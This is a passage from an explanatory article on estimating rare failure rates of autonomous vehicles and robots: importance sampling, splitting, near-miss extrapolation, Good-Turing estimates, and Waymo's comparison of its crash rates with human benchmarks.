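Plain simulation would give the same bound with 30,000 runs. The weights average one over all the runs, so the largest is at least one, and a bound of this kind can never be tighter than the rule of three. Importance sampling lets a tester estimate the probability of known failures with few runs, but ruling out other failures takes no fewer runs than plain simulation unless the tester assumes something about where they can be.

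Ray and Thakkar point out that rare-event methods typically report a single estimate or an interval that is accurate only for large samples. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) recommends inequalities that hold for weighted samples of any size. The simplest, Hoeffding's, gives an interval of ±*W*√(ln(2/0.05) / 2*n*) at 95% confidence. With *W* = 2 and 60,000 runs, that is about ±1.1%, which is valid but over 100 times the town's limit. Inequalities that use the observed scatter give narrower intervals.

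### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* is another way to estimate a small failure probability. The tester chooses a series of danger levels between an ordinary crossing and a collision, such as ever smaller gaps between the robot and a van. Whenever a simulated crossing reaches the next level, the computer saves its state and runs several copies from that point, each with new random events. The probability of a collision is the product of the probabilities of getting from each level to the next.

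A probability of 10⁻⁶ might break down into six stages with a probability of 0.1 each. With 1,000 independent runs in each stage, the squared relative errors roughly add up:

6 × (1 − 0.1) / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.054

The relative error is the square root of the relative variance, about 23%. Plain simulation would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision, while splitting uses 6,000. The number of stages also affects the error. With three stages, each with a probability of 0.01 and 2,000 runs, the relative error would be about 39%.

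These figures describe an ideal case. In practice, only about 100 of the 1,000 runs reach the next level, so the next 1,000 all start from those 100 moments and share their histories. If few random events remain after the split, the ten copies of a crossing may all end the same way. Like the adaptive searches, splitting works best when danger builds gradually. A crossing in which the robot mistakes a slow van for a parked one may look safe until just before the impact, and splitting never copies a run that doesn't reach the first danger level. In the artificial problem that Arief and colleagues used, splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

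### Accelerated tests of automated driving

Much of the work on these methods has concerned driverless cars. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, studied what happens when a human driver cuts in ahead of an automated car. Instrumented cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had recorded about 400,000 lane changes. The researchers modelled each cut-in with three numbers: the other vehicle's speed, the gap, and the time to collision. They used the cross-entropy method to shift the gaps and times to collision toward more dangerous values. The simulated car under test had cruise control and an emergency braking system modelled on a 2011 Volvo's.

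The researchers reported that testing became 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than ordinary driving, measured in miles. Estimating the crash rate to within 20%, at 80% confidence, took 4,020 simulated miles, compared with 47 million miles on the road. Part of that speedup came from skipping the driving between relevant lane changes, which averaged one every 7.6 miles for a car in Ann Arbor. For *conflicts*, in which the cars come too close without necessarily touching, the researchers also compared importance sampling with plain simulation of the same lane changes. Importance sampling needed 364 runs instead of 5,900, about 16 times fewer. But tuning had already taken ten rounds of 100 runs, and with those included, a single estimate took only about four times fewer runs. Tuning matters less for crashes, which are so rare that plain simulation would need about six million lane changes.

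In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) attempted a much harder problem. They simulated six cars on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. About 500 variables described each run, most of them parameters of a neural network that imitated human drivers. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a chosen threshold, such as 0.14 seconds. Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation, mainly by boxing in the car under test and speeding up the cars behind it.

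The published estimates suggest a smaller benefit than that range implies. For a car that drove mainly by lidar, 100,000 importance-sampling runs estimated a probability of about 20 in a million, with a standard error of 9 in a million, compared with 14 in a million for the same number of plain simulation runs. However, tuning took another 500,000 runs, and plain simulation with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 6 in a million. For a car that drove by camera, tuning took only 20,000 runs, and importance sampling kept a real advantage at the strictest threshold. Across four thresholds for each car, importance sampling gave the lower estimate in seven of the eight comparisons. That could be chance, since the estimates for different thresholds share the same runs, but the same pattern would appear if importance sampling had missed part of the failure region.

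Importance sampling gets harder as the number of variables grows, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its random events. Suppose the tester shifts 500 normally distributed variables by a tenth of a standard deviation each, and none of them affects whether the car crashes. Together, the shifts multiply the number of runs needed by about *e*⁵, or 150. With 2,000 such variables, the factor would be almost 500 million.

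Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, dealt with this by changing simulated highway traffic only at selected moments. Drivers behave naturally except at those moments, when one nearby car becomes more likely to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Only those moments affect the weights. The approach is plausible because most serious crashes involve few vehicles. Crashes with only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries in American road crashes in 2018. The program chooses the moments using a stand-in model of the car under test, so if the car fails in ways the stand-in doesn't, the simulation may include too few tests of those failures.

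Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose the dangerous moves. Crashes are so rare that ordinary training gave the network almost nothing to learn from, so the researchers discarded every moment when no crash was near, which removed 99.3% of the data in one training problem. On a two-lane highway, they needed about 91,000 tests of 400 metres each, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed in plain simulation. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent as in natural traffic, but the number of tests fell by a smaller factor because the weights of the crashes varied.

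| Study | Event | Plain simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Lam and colleagues | Conflict after a cut-in | 5,900 runs | 364 runs, after tuning |
| O'Kelly and colleagues | Time to collision below a threshold | Same number of runs | 2 to 20 times as many events, after tuning |
| Feng, Sun and colleagues | Crash on a highway | 190 million runs | 91,000 runs, after training |
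| Feng, Sun and colleagues | Crash at a roundabout | 8.9 million runs | 3,760 runs, after training |

Feng, Sun and colleagues also ran all 234 million tests of the plain simulation and checked that the two crash rates agreed. At the rate they found, those tests contain only about 37 crashes. That is enough to detect an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two, but not one that is 20% too low, and it gives little information about the rarer types of crash. The check was useful because a simpler way of training the network had underestimated the crash rate.

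*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated scenario where another vehicle cuts in while sensor noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. Two learned search methods, one of them adaptive stress testing, found failures where plain simulation had found none. Such methods can therefore still work on a much more capable driving system than the simple models in most earlier studies, although finding failures is easier than measuring their rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models.

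### Trying to certify that nothing is missing

Arief and colleagues proposed guarding against missed failures by estimating an upper limit on the failure rate rather than the rate itself. The tester gets this limit by treating every condition as a failure unless there is a reason to consider it safe.

The reason is *orthogonal monotonicity*, the assumption that a system that fails under some conditions also fails whenever every condition is at least as extreme. Each safe run therefore clears all the milder conditions. If the robot crosses safely with a van at 60 km/h and a pedestrian two metres away, the tester assumes it is also safe with any slower van and more distant pedestrian. Conditions that no safe run has cleared count as possible failures.

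The boundary of the cleared region has many corners, and importance sampling needs a separate bell curve at each important one. The researchers therefore train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, and adjust it until it lies entirely within the cleared region. A search program then finds the most likely point in each part of the possible failure region, and the final runs sample around those points.

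In a simulation of one car following another, the lead driver's acceleration changed at random 15 times in a minute. The smoother boundary needed 42 sampling points, compared with 5,644 for the jagged one. Plain simulation never produced a crash. The researchers say 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, could estimate an upper limit on the crash rate with a relative error of about 1%, while plain simulation would need 3.7 months to check a crash rate near 10⁻⁸. The 1% error applies only to the upper limit, and the true crash rate could be far below that limit.

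The guarantee holds only if the assumption does, and driving software has provided direct evidence against it. Li and colleagues found that five of eight autopilots sometimes failed a test after passing a harder one. The robot that collides with very slow vans also violates the assumption, since a safe crossing with a van at 60 km/h does not imply a safe crossing with one at 10 km/h. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no guarantee for such systems, and suggest learning a different description of the conditions in which the assumption would hold. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) develops the same framework further. For now, the framework seems best suited to simple components such as an emergency brake, where engineers can defend the assumption on physical grounds.

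### How far a simulated rate carries over

Even a perfect estimate of a robot's collision rate in a simulated town can differ from the real rate. Conditions may occur at the wrong frequencies in the simulation, or the simulated robot or the people around it may behave differently from the real ones.

Small errors in the frequencies can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. If van speeds have a standard deviation of 11 km/h instead of 10, the share of vans above 90 km/h rises from 3.2 to about 14 per 100,000. The collision rate of the robot that hits all of them then rises from a third of the town's limit to well above it. The team could easily distinguish a standard deviation of 10 from one of 11 by measuring 1,000 vans. But those 1,000 would most likely include none above 90 km/h, so the team would have almost no evidence that speeds still follow a bell curve in that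 range.

O'Kelly and colleagues consider the estimated probability meaningful only to the extent that the tester can estimate the true distribution of road conditions and human driving. Their method can still find dangerous situations when that distribution is wrong. Feng, Yan and colleagues built their traffic from records of dry highways in daylight, so their crash rates do not apply to wet roads at night, however many simulations they run.

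Records of ordinary driving also contain very few crashes, so a simulation that copies them may produce the wrong number of crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a crash-rate test that addresses this by adding human errors to the simulated traffic. A computer adjusts the probability of each type of error from a base value until the simulated frequency of each type of crash is as close as possible to the recorded one. The calculation assumes that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to the error's probability. This holds only for small changes, so the computer repeats the calculation in small steps.

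*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports a traffic simulation that reproduces the recorded rate, type and severity of crashes in a complex urban setting. Matching these crash statistics is an advance on copying ordinary driving, but it doesn't establish how often an automated car would crash. More distraction or more speeding could explain the same number of crashes between human drivers. If the automated car handles speeding drivers well and distracted ones badly, its collision rate will depend on which explanation is correct. The paper adds that people may drive differently around automated cars, which records of purely human traffic can't show.

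Simulated crashes can also develop in unrealistic ways. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), a real driver forms an intention, notices the danger, and then brakes or swerves before any collision. Many simulations leave out that emergency response. A simulated van that never brakes would hit the robot too often and too hard, so this error makes the robot look worse than it is.

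Testers can check part of a simulation on a track. Feng, Sun and colleagues drove a real Lincoln saloon with open-source driving software around a highway track and an urban one, while a computer supplied virtual traffic synchronised with the car's movements. The tyres, brakes and delays were real, but the sensors had no physical cars to detect, so a test like this is more informative about planning and control than about perception.

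A more direct check is to repeat simulated tests with real objects. Suppose the robot's team picks 20 simulated crossings that ended in a collision and 20 that ended safely, and stages all 40 on a range with a foam car. Twelve of the simulated collisions happen again, and one of the safe crossings ends in a collision. Agreement of 60% on the dangerous tests and 95% on the safe ones might seem good, with the simulator erring on the side of caution.

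For estimating a rate, it would be a terrible result. Suppose the simulated collision rate is one in 10,000, and the same percentages hold for all crossings. The real rate is then

0.0001 × 0.60 + 0.9999 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05

or about one collision in 20 crossings, nearly all of them in crossings that were safe in simulation. The percentages probably wouldn't hold for all crossings, since the team would have staged difficult ones. But even if all 20 safe crossings had stayed safe on the range, they would rule out only disagreement rates above about 14%. To rule out a rate above the town's limit, the team would need about 30,000 ordinary real crossings, the same number as for a zero-failure test without any simulation.

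### Correcting simulation with real trials

Real trials can still correct a simulation efficiently when failures are common. The team runs a few crossings on the street, recreates each one in simulation, and records how often the two outcomes differ. It then adjusts the average of a much larger number of simulated crossings:

corrected rate = average of all simulated outcomes + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

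If the simulation is wrong by the same amount in the simulated crossings and in the pairs, the errors cancel. The variance of the corrected rate is σₛ²/*N* + σ_d²/*n*, where *N* is the number of simulated crossings, *n* the number of pairs, σₛ² the variance of the simulated outcomes and σ_d² the variance of the differences. When *N* is large enough, the first term is negligible and the variance is approximately σ_d²/*n*.

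Suppose the robot succeeds in 92% of 50,000 simulated crossings, with success defined as in the designed experiment. The team also makes its 500 real crossings and simulates each one. In 20 pairs the robot succeeds only in simulation, and in five it succeeds only on the street. The correction is −15/500, or −3 percentage points, so the corrected success rate is 89%. Its standard error is about 1.0 point, compared with 1.4 for the 500 real crossings alone. Without the simulation, the team would need nearly 1,000 real crossings to estimate the success rate as precisely.

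The team's gain depends on how well the simulation predicts individual outcomes. If the correlation between real and simulated outcomes is ρ, even unlimited simulation can make the real trials as informative as at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many. Here ρ is 0.72, so the limit is about 2.1. If ρ were 0.3, the gain would be at most about 10%. The team must also base the correction on crossings it hasn't used to adjust the simulator. If it has already adjusted the simulator to match these 500, their real and simulated outcomes will agree more closely than those of new crossings would.

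The same calculation is almost useless for collisions. If the robot collides once in 10,000 crossings, there is a 95% chance that 500 real crossings include no collision. The simulated copies would most likely include none either, so every difference would be zero. The formula would give a correction of zero with a standard error of zero, and the team would report the simulated rate unchanged. But 500 pairs without a disagreement cannot rule out rare disagreements, just as 500 crossings without a collision cannot rule out rare collisions. To learn how often real collisions happen in crossings that look safe in simulation, the team has to observe such collisions, or enough real crossings to show that they are rare.

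Staging dangerous conditions helps with failures the team already knows about. If a low sun behind a pedestrian causes collisions in 30% of simulated crossings, the team can recreate those conditions on a range with a foam car and a dummy. If the robot collides in 24 of 60 staged crossings, the real probability under those conditions is about 40%, with a standard error of six points. In a town where one crossing in 100,000 has these conditions, the corrected rate for this failure mode is four per million crossings, instead of the three estimated from simulation. Sixty real trials are enough because collisions are common under these conditions. The one-in-100,000 frequency has to come from records of the town's weather and traffic, and the 60 trials provide no information about collisions with other causes.

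## Inferring unseen failures from observed ones

Even if none of the delivery robot's 500 ordinary crossings ends in a collision, they contain some evidence about failures the team has not yet seen. In some crossings a van passes uncomfortably close, and in others the robot does something odd, such as stopping halfway across for a shadow. The team can use the close passes to estimate how often collisions will happen, and the odd behaviours to estimate how much behaviour it has yet to see.

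### From near misses to collisions

Researchers who study road junctions have a similar problem, because a single junction may have only one or two crashes a year. Near misses are far more common, but *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that counting them does not by itself give the likelihood of a crash. Analysts can estimate that likelihood from near misses using *extreme value theory*, which shows that the extreme end of a wide range of distributions has roughly one of a small family of shapes. They can fit one of these shapes to the near misses and extend it to the point of contact.

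Suppose the team records the smallest time to collision in each crossing. One option is to divide the record into blocks, such as sessions of 20 crossings, and keep only the most dangerous value in each. From 500 crossings, this leaves 25 values. The other option, *peaks over threshold*, keeps every crossing in which the time to collision fell below some threshold. If *y* is the amount by which a crossing went below it, the chance that such a crossing goes below by more than *y* is approximately

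(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is negative, no value can be more than σ/|ξ| beyond the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is two seconds, and the time to collision falls below it in 100 of the 500 crossings, averaging 1.58 seconds in those 100. A collision means a time to collision of zero, which is two seconds below the threshold. If the best fit is ξ = −0.2 and σ = 0.5, a crossing that goes below the threshold has a 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, chance of ending in a collision. Since a fifth of crossings go below the threshold, the estimated collision rate is 0.64 per 10,000 crossings, which is within the town's limit.

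The estimate is very sensitive to ξ. With 100 values, ξ has a standard error of about 0.08, so the data are quite consistent with −0.1 or −0.3. If σ changes so that the average stays the same, the results are:

| ξ | σ | Estimated collisions per 10,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.46 | 6.5 |
| −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| −0.3 | 0.54 | 0 |

At two standard errors above the best fit, the failure rate is about 12 per 10,000 crossings. This is lower than the zero-failure bound, which is 60 per 10,000 after 500 crossings without a failure. But we cannot tell from the near misses whether the robot meets the limit of 1 per 10,000. Even after 32,000 crossings, slightly more than the zero-failure test requires, the estimate would be uncertain by a factor of two or more in either direction.

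The choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty. If it is too loose, the fit includes ordinary crossings that do not belong to the tail, and if it is too strict, too few values are left to fit. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) used 4,189 lane changes and found that the threshold method did better than the block method. But the crash estimates varied so much that the paper recommends reporting *return levels* instead. For the robot, a return level might be the time to collision that one crossing in 1,000 falls below.

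### Predictions checked against recorded crashes

The most direct check is to predict crashes from near misses and compare the predictions with crash records. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*, did this for rear-end crashes at three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia. They had 11 hours of video and three years of insurance records. Their measure was the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next one reaching it. They compared several ways of setting the threshold, including five models that estimate it along with everything else. Some of the estimates, in crashes per year, were:

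| Method | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded crashes | 4.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Lognormal model | 5.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Gamma model | 13.2 | 2.7 | 130.5 |
| Threshold chosen by eye from plots | 23.8 | 0.2 | 357.2 |
| Threshold from quantile regression | 44.1 | 6.5 | 198.8 |

The lognormal model's averages are close to the records, but its 95% interval for the third junction runs from 0 to 37.9. A planner with only the near-miss data could also have chosen a much worse method. Of the five models that estimated the threshold, the gamma model had the second-best fit, yet it overestimated crashes at the third junction by a factor of 40. Quantile regression matched the distribution of severe near misses slightly better than the lognormal model, but was wrong by a factor of 60. A good fit to near misses is therefore weak evidence that the extrapolation to crashes is right.

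Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tried the same kind of prediction with simulated near misses. They simulated five junctions in Leeds for five hours each, using a traffic model trained on over 1,000 hours of recorded driving. The junctions had between 0.33 and 2.67 recorded crashes a year. All five predictions fell within the 95% intervals around the recorded rates when the researchers analysed each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, but only three did when they pooled the hours.

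This is a weaker success than it sounds, because the intervals are so wide that predicting 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five. The paper's formula also multiplies the chance that one severe near miss is a crash by the number of observation periods in a year, but leaves out the number of severe near misses in each period. If the researchers calculated their predictions this way, the agreement may be partly due to luck.

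Counting the simulated crashes directly gave far worse results. At the junction with 2.67 recorded crashes a year, the count implied 47,304. This was partly because the simulation was so short that even one crash in its five hours would imply 1,752 a year. But 47,304 corresponds to 27 crashes in five hours, so the model was also producing crashes far too often. Liu and colleagues suggest that its training data contained plenty of near misses but too few crashes for it to learn how crashes arise.

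Comparing predicted crashes with actual ones requires crash records. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied extreme value models to data from Waymo's sensors but had no crashes to check the predictions against, so it used severe near misses instead. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses.

### Collisions that leave no near misses

Extending the tail makes sense only if collisions are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. A robot that judges gaps slightly badly will have many close passes for every collision, so its close passes help estimate its collision rate. But a robot that fails to detect a van sets off as if the road were empty, so it can collide without having had many close passes.

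Suppose the robot fails to detect an approaching vehicle in one crossing in 5,000, and half of these crossings end in a collision. This adds one collision per 10,000 crossings to the 0.64 from misjudged gaps, so the robot exceeds the town's limit. Yet there is a 90% chance that none of the 500 test crossings includes an undetected vehicle. All the recorded near misses would then come from misjudged gaps, and the fitted tail would describe only those. Undetected vehicles also cause near misses, but about as rarely as they cause collisions.

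If the team calculates the time to collision from the robot's own sensors, an undetected van has no time to collision, however close it comes, so the near miss goes unrecorded. The team needs separate roadside cameras to record it. It should also sort the near misses by cause and fit a tail only for causes with enough of them. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, lists a crash into an articulated bus in connection with unexpected obstacles and vehicle types. A record of close passes with ordinary cars would probably be of little use in estimating the risk of such a crash.

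### How much behaviour remains unseen

Another calculation uses the variety of the robot's odd behaviours rather than how close the robot came to a collision. Suppose the engineers sort these behaviours into modes and find that five modes occurred exactly once in 500 crossings. The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, of the probability that the next crossing shows a new mode is then 5/500, or 1%.

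To see why, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a crossing shows mode *i*, and assume that each crossing shows at most one mode. For crossing *n* + 1 to reveal mode *i* for the first time, the mode must be absent from the first *n* crossings and then occur. Adding up over all the modes, the average probability of seeing something new is

Σ *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

A mode occurs exactly once in *n* crossings with probability *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. If *s*₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once, the average value of *s*₁/*n* is therefore

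Σ *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums are almost equal because they differ only in whether the exponent is *n* or *n* − 1. The calculation needs no assumption about how many modes exist or how common each one is.

The 1% is a rough estimate for all the unseen modes together. Its standard error is about √(*s*₁ + 2*s*₂)/*n*, where *s*₂ is the number of modes seen exactly twice. With three such modes, that is 0.7 percentage points. The estimate also depends on how the engineers sort the behaviours. If they decide that stopping for a puddle and stopping for a shop window are both responses to reflections, two modes seen once become one mode seen twice, and the estimate falls to 0.6%. If they merged the behaviours until every mode had been seen at least twice, the estimate would fall to zero, even though 500 crossings can easily miss a mode that occurs once in 1,000.

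The trials must also follow the operational profile, so the crossings from the designed experiment would not do.

### Counting species in software

Ecologists use this estimate to judge how many species a survey has missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer tests software with huge numbers of random inputs. Each input corresponds to an animal, and its species is the path it takes through the tested software, together with whether it causes a crash.

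His main example is a week of fuzzing on a widely used image library. The fuzzer had no crashes to report, and the time since it last found a new path was a poor guide to progress, sometimes changing ten-thousandfold within seconds. The Good-Turing estimate was much steadier:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
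| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

A first crash would count as a new species, so Böhme treats the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same claim. The claim holds on average, but the rule of three gives a tighter bound. After 124.8 million inputs without a crash, the rule puts the crash rate below 0.024 in a million, about 30 times lower than the Good-Turing estimate. For the robot, 500 crossings without a collision limit the collision rate to 0.6%, while the Good-Turing estimate is 1%. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging how much behaviour remains untested, especially where testers might not recognise a failure.

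Ecologists also estimate the number of unseen species, using the *Chao1* formula, *s*₁²/(2*s*₂). For the robot, it gives about four unseen modes, which is better read as a minimum because extremely rare modes hardly affect the counts. In the image library, the formula implied a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the second estimate was too low.

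Fuzzers also favour inputs similar to those that recently found something new, which violates the assumption of a constant source. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found reasonably small estimation errors despite this. He notes that the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate.

### Have we seen every kind of traffic?

Companies that test driverless cars in simulation often start from a list of scenario types, such as cutting in or emergency braking, and they never test a type that is missing from the list. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, proposed a rule for deciding when the list is complete. They treated this as a *coupon collector's problem*, similar to working out how many packets of football stickers a child must buy to complete an album.

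The tester adds one imaginary, undiscovered scenario type to the known ones and chooses a probability for it. A computer simulates how many driving samples are needed for a 99% chance of seeing every type at least once. In one example with 45 known types, an imaginary type that makes up one scenario in 10,000 requires 46,561 samples. The tester already has 50,000, so the list of known types passes. A type ten times rarer requires 512,982, so the tester has to keep collecting. Three of the four sets of frequencies in the study, including this one, are invented.

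The number of samples required depends almost entirely on the rarest type, so the method is close to a zero-failure test, whose formula gives 46,049 and about 460,500 samples. The method also allows for only one missing type. If there were 100 missing types, each making up one scenario in 10,000, the chance that 50,000 samples include all of them would be only about one half.

A Good-Turing estimate would help here. Suppose 1,000 undiscovered types each make up one scenario in 100,000, or 1% of driving in total. In 50,000 samples, about 300 of them would appear exactly once. Dividing 300 by 50,000 gives an estimate that types not yet seen make up about 0.6% of driving, a clear sign that the list is far from complete.

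Both methods assume that the samples are independent and come from everywhere the car will drive. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found on mountain roads. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask the related question of whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain.

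### When repairs barely help

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that the common approach of driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on may never produce an acceptably safe vehicle. Rare surprises may have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which many very rare events together account for a large share of the risk. If so, each repair removes a problem that would rarely have recurred.

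Two invented robots make the argument concrete. Both start with ten failures per 10,000 crossings. One has ten failure modes, each occurring once in 10,000 crossings. The other has 10,000 modes, each occurring once in ten million. Suppose the engineers repair every mode perfectly the first time they see it. The remaining failures per 10,000 crossings would on average be:

| Crossings tested | Ten modes | 10,000 modes |
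|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 9.99 |
| 50,000 | 0.07 | 9.95 |
| 1 million | practically none | 9.05 |

The robot with ten failure modes needs about 23,000 crossings of testing and repair to get down to one failure per 10,000 crossings. The other robot needs 23 million crossings and about 9,000 separate repairs. Most real systems probably fall between the two. The command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini described seems to be an example.

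A larger fleet would not change the failure rate per crossing, but it would make the problem much more visible. Squair (2018) draws this conclusion from Koopman's argument in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. A thousand robots with 10,000 modes each, making 500 crossings a week, would have about 500 failures a week, nearly all of them new to the engineers.

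The argument depends on each repair fixing only one mode. If the robot stops for a puddle and the engineers improve how it handles reflections in general, they may remove hundreds of modes at once. Koopman agrees that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help, but doesn't think it will be enough. He wants vehicles that can tell when something is unfamiliar and stay safe anyway. If the robot recognised 90% of the situations that would otherwise make it fail, and stopped safely each time, its failure rate would drop tenfold however many modes it had. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" for such cases, and adds that the industry needs to get serious about how well it works.

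### Telling the two cases apart

Repeated failures are the most useful evidence. If the team tests one fixed version of each invented robot for 50,000 crossings, each robot will fail about 50 times. The robot with ten modes will fail about five times in each, while the other will fail once in each of about 50 different modes. The Good-Turing estimate of the rate of failures from unseen modes will be close to zero for the first robot and ten per 10,000 crossings for the second.

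A few failures are not enough to tell whether a system has many unseen failure modes. A robot with ten equally common modes has a 30% chance that its first five failures all come from different modes. For the first ten failures, the chance is only 0.04%, so ten failures from ten different modes would be strong evidence that the robot has many more modes.

If the engineers repair each failure immediately, no mode can repeat, and even the robot with ten modes will show only new ones. The team should instead look at the failure rate after the repairs. The robot with ten modes will soon stop failing, while the other will keep failing at almost the same rate. The team can also keep the old version and run it on the same recorded situations to find out which failures would have happened again.

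With only 500 crossings, the team would probably have to use odd behaviours or near misses instead of collisions. This works only if the causes of those events are spread over common and rare modes in much the same way as the causes of collisions. The team can also test directly how far its repairs generalize. After repairing the robot's response to one puddle, it can test the robot on wet paint, shop windows and polished metal that the engineers did not use for the repair. If the robot now handles those too, one repair has removed many rare modes, and further testing and repair may be worthwhile.

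## What driverless fleets show on public roads

The delivery robot's 500 crossings are all the road evidence its makers will have before launch. A fleet in service gathers evidence much faster. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest record of this kind. According to Waymo (2026), its cars drive more than four million miles a week without anyone at the wheel.

By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

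| Outcome of the crash | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

The crash counts can be calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The miles were driven in ordinary traffic, so the data don't depend on how realistic a simulator is. It is still difficult to find a fair human comparison and to draw conclusions about the worst crashes from so few of them.

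### How Waymo builds its benchmark

The human rates, known as benchmark rates, come from state records of police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo limits the data to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, on the kinds of surface street its cars use, so freeways are excluded. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, applied this approach to the first 56.7 million miles.

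A robotaxi company counts only its own cars and its own miles, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first number would make it look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

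Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive within each county. Suppose human drivers average two crashes per million miles downtown and 0.5 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, so their overall rate is 0.8. If robotaxis do 60% of their driving downtown, the right benchmark is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.4. Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for the time of day, because the states publish mileage only as an annual average. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is probably too low if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than humans do, and too high if they do a smaller share.

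Another correction accounts for crashes that nobody reports to the police. These are 32% of injury crashes by a federal estimate, so the true number is about 1.47 times the police count (1 / 0.68). Waymo applies this correction only to the human benchmark for injuries of any severity. Without it, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The benchmark for serious injuries is not corrected, so if some serious crashes among human drivers go unreported, Waymo's advantage is larger than the published figure.

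Waymo is less careful in its publicity than in its method. In September 2026 it announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. It based this on its cars having had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected. That figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and would be about 510 without the correction for unreported crashes.

Waymo's crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records leave out such vehicles too. This treats both sets of data the same way, but it may omit the kind of harm these cars are most likely to cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that drove onto a freeway by mistake in October 2025 and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV driver swerved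 around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Since neither vehicle appears to have touched the Waymo, this crash would not have counted even on a surface street.

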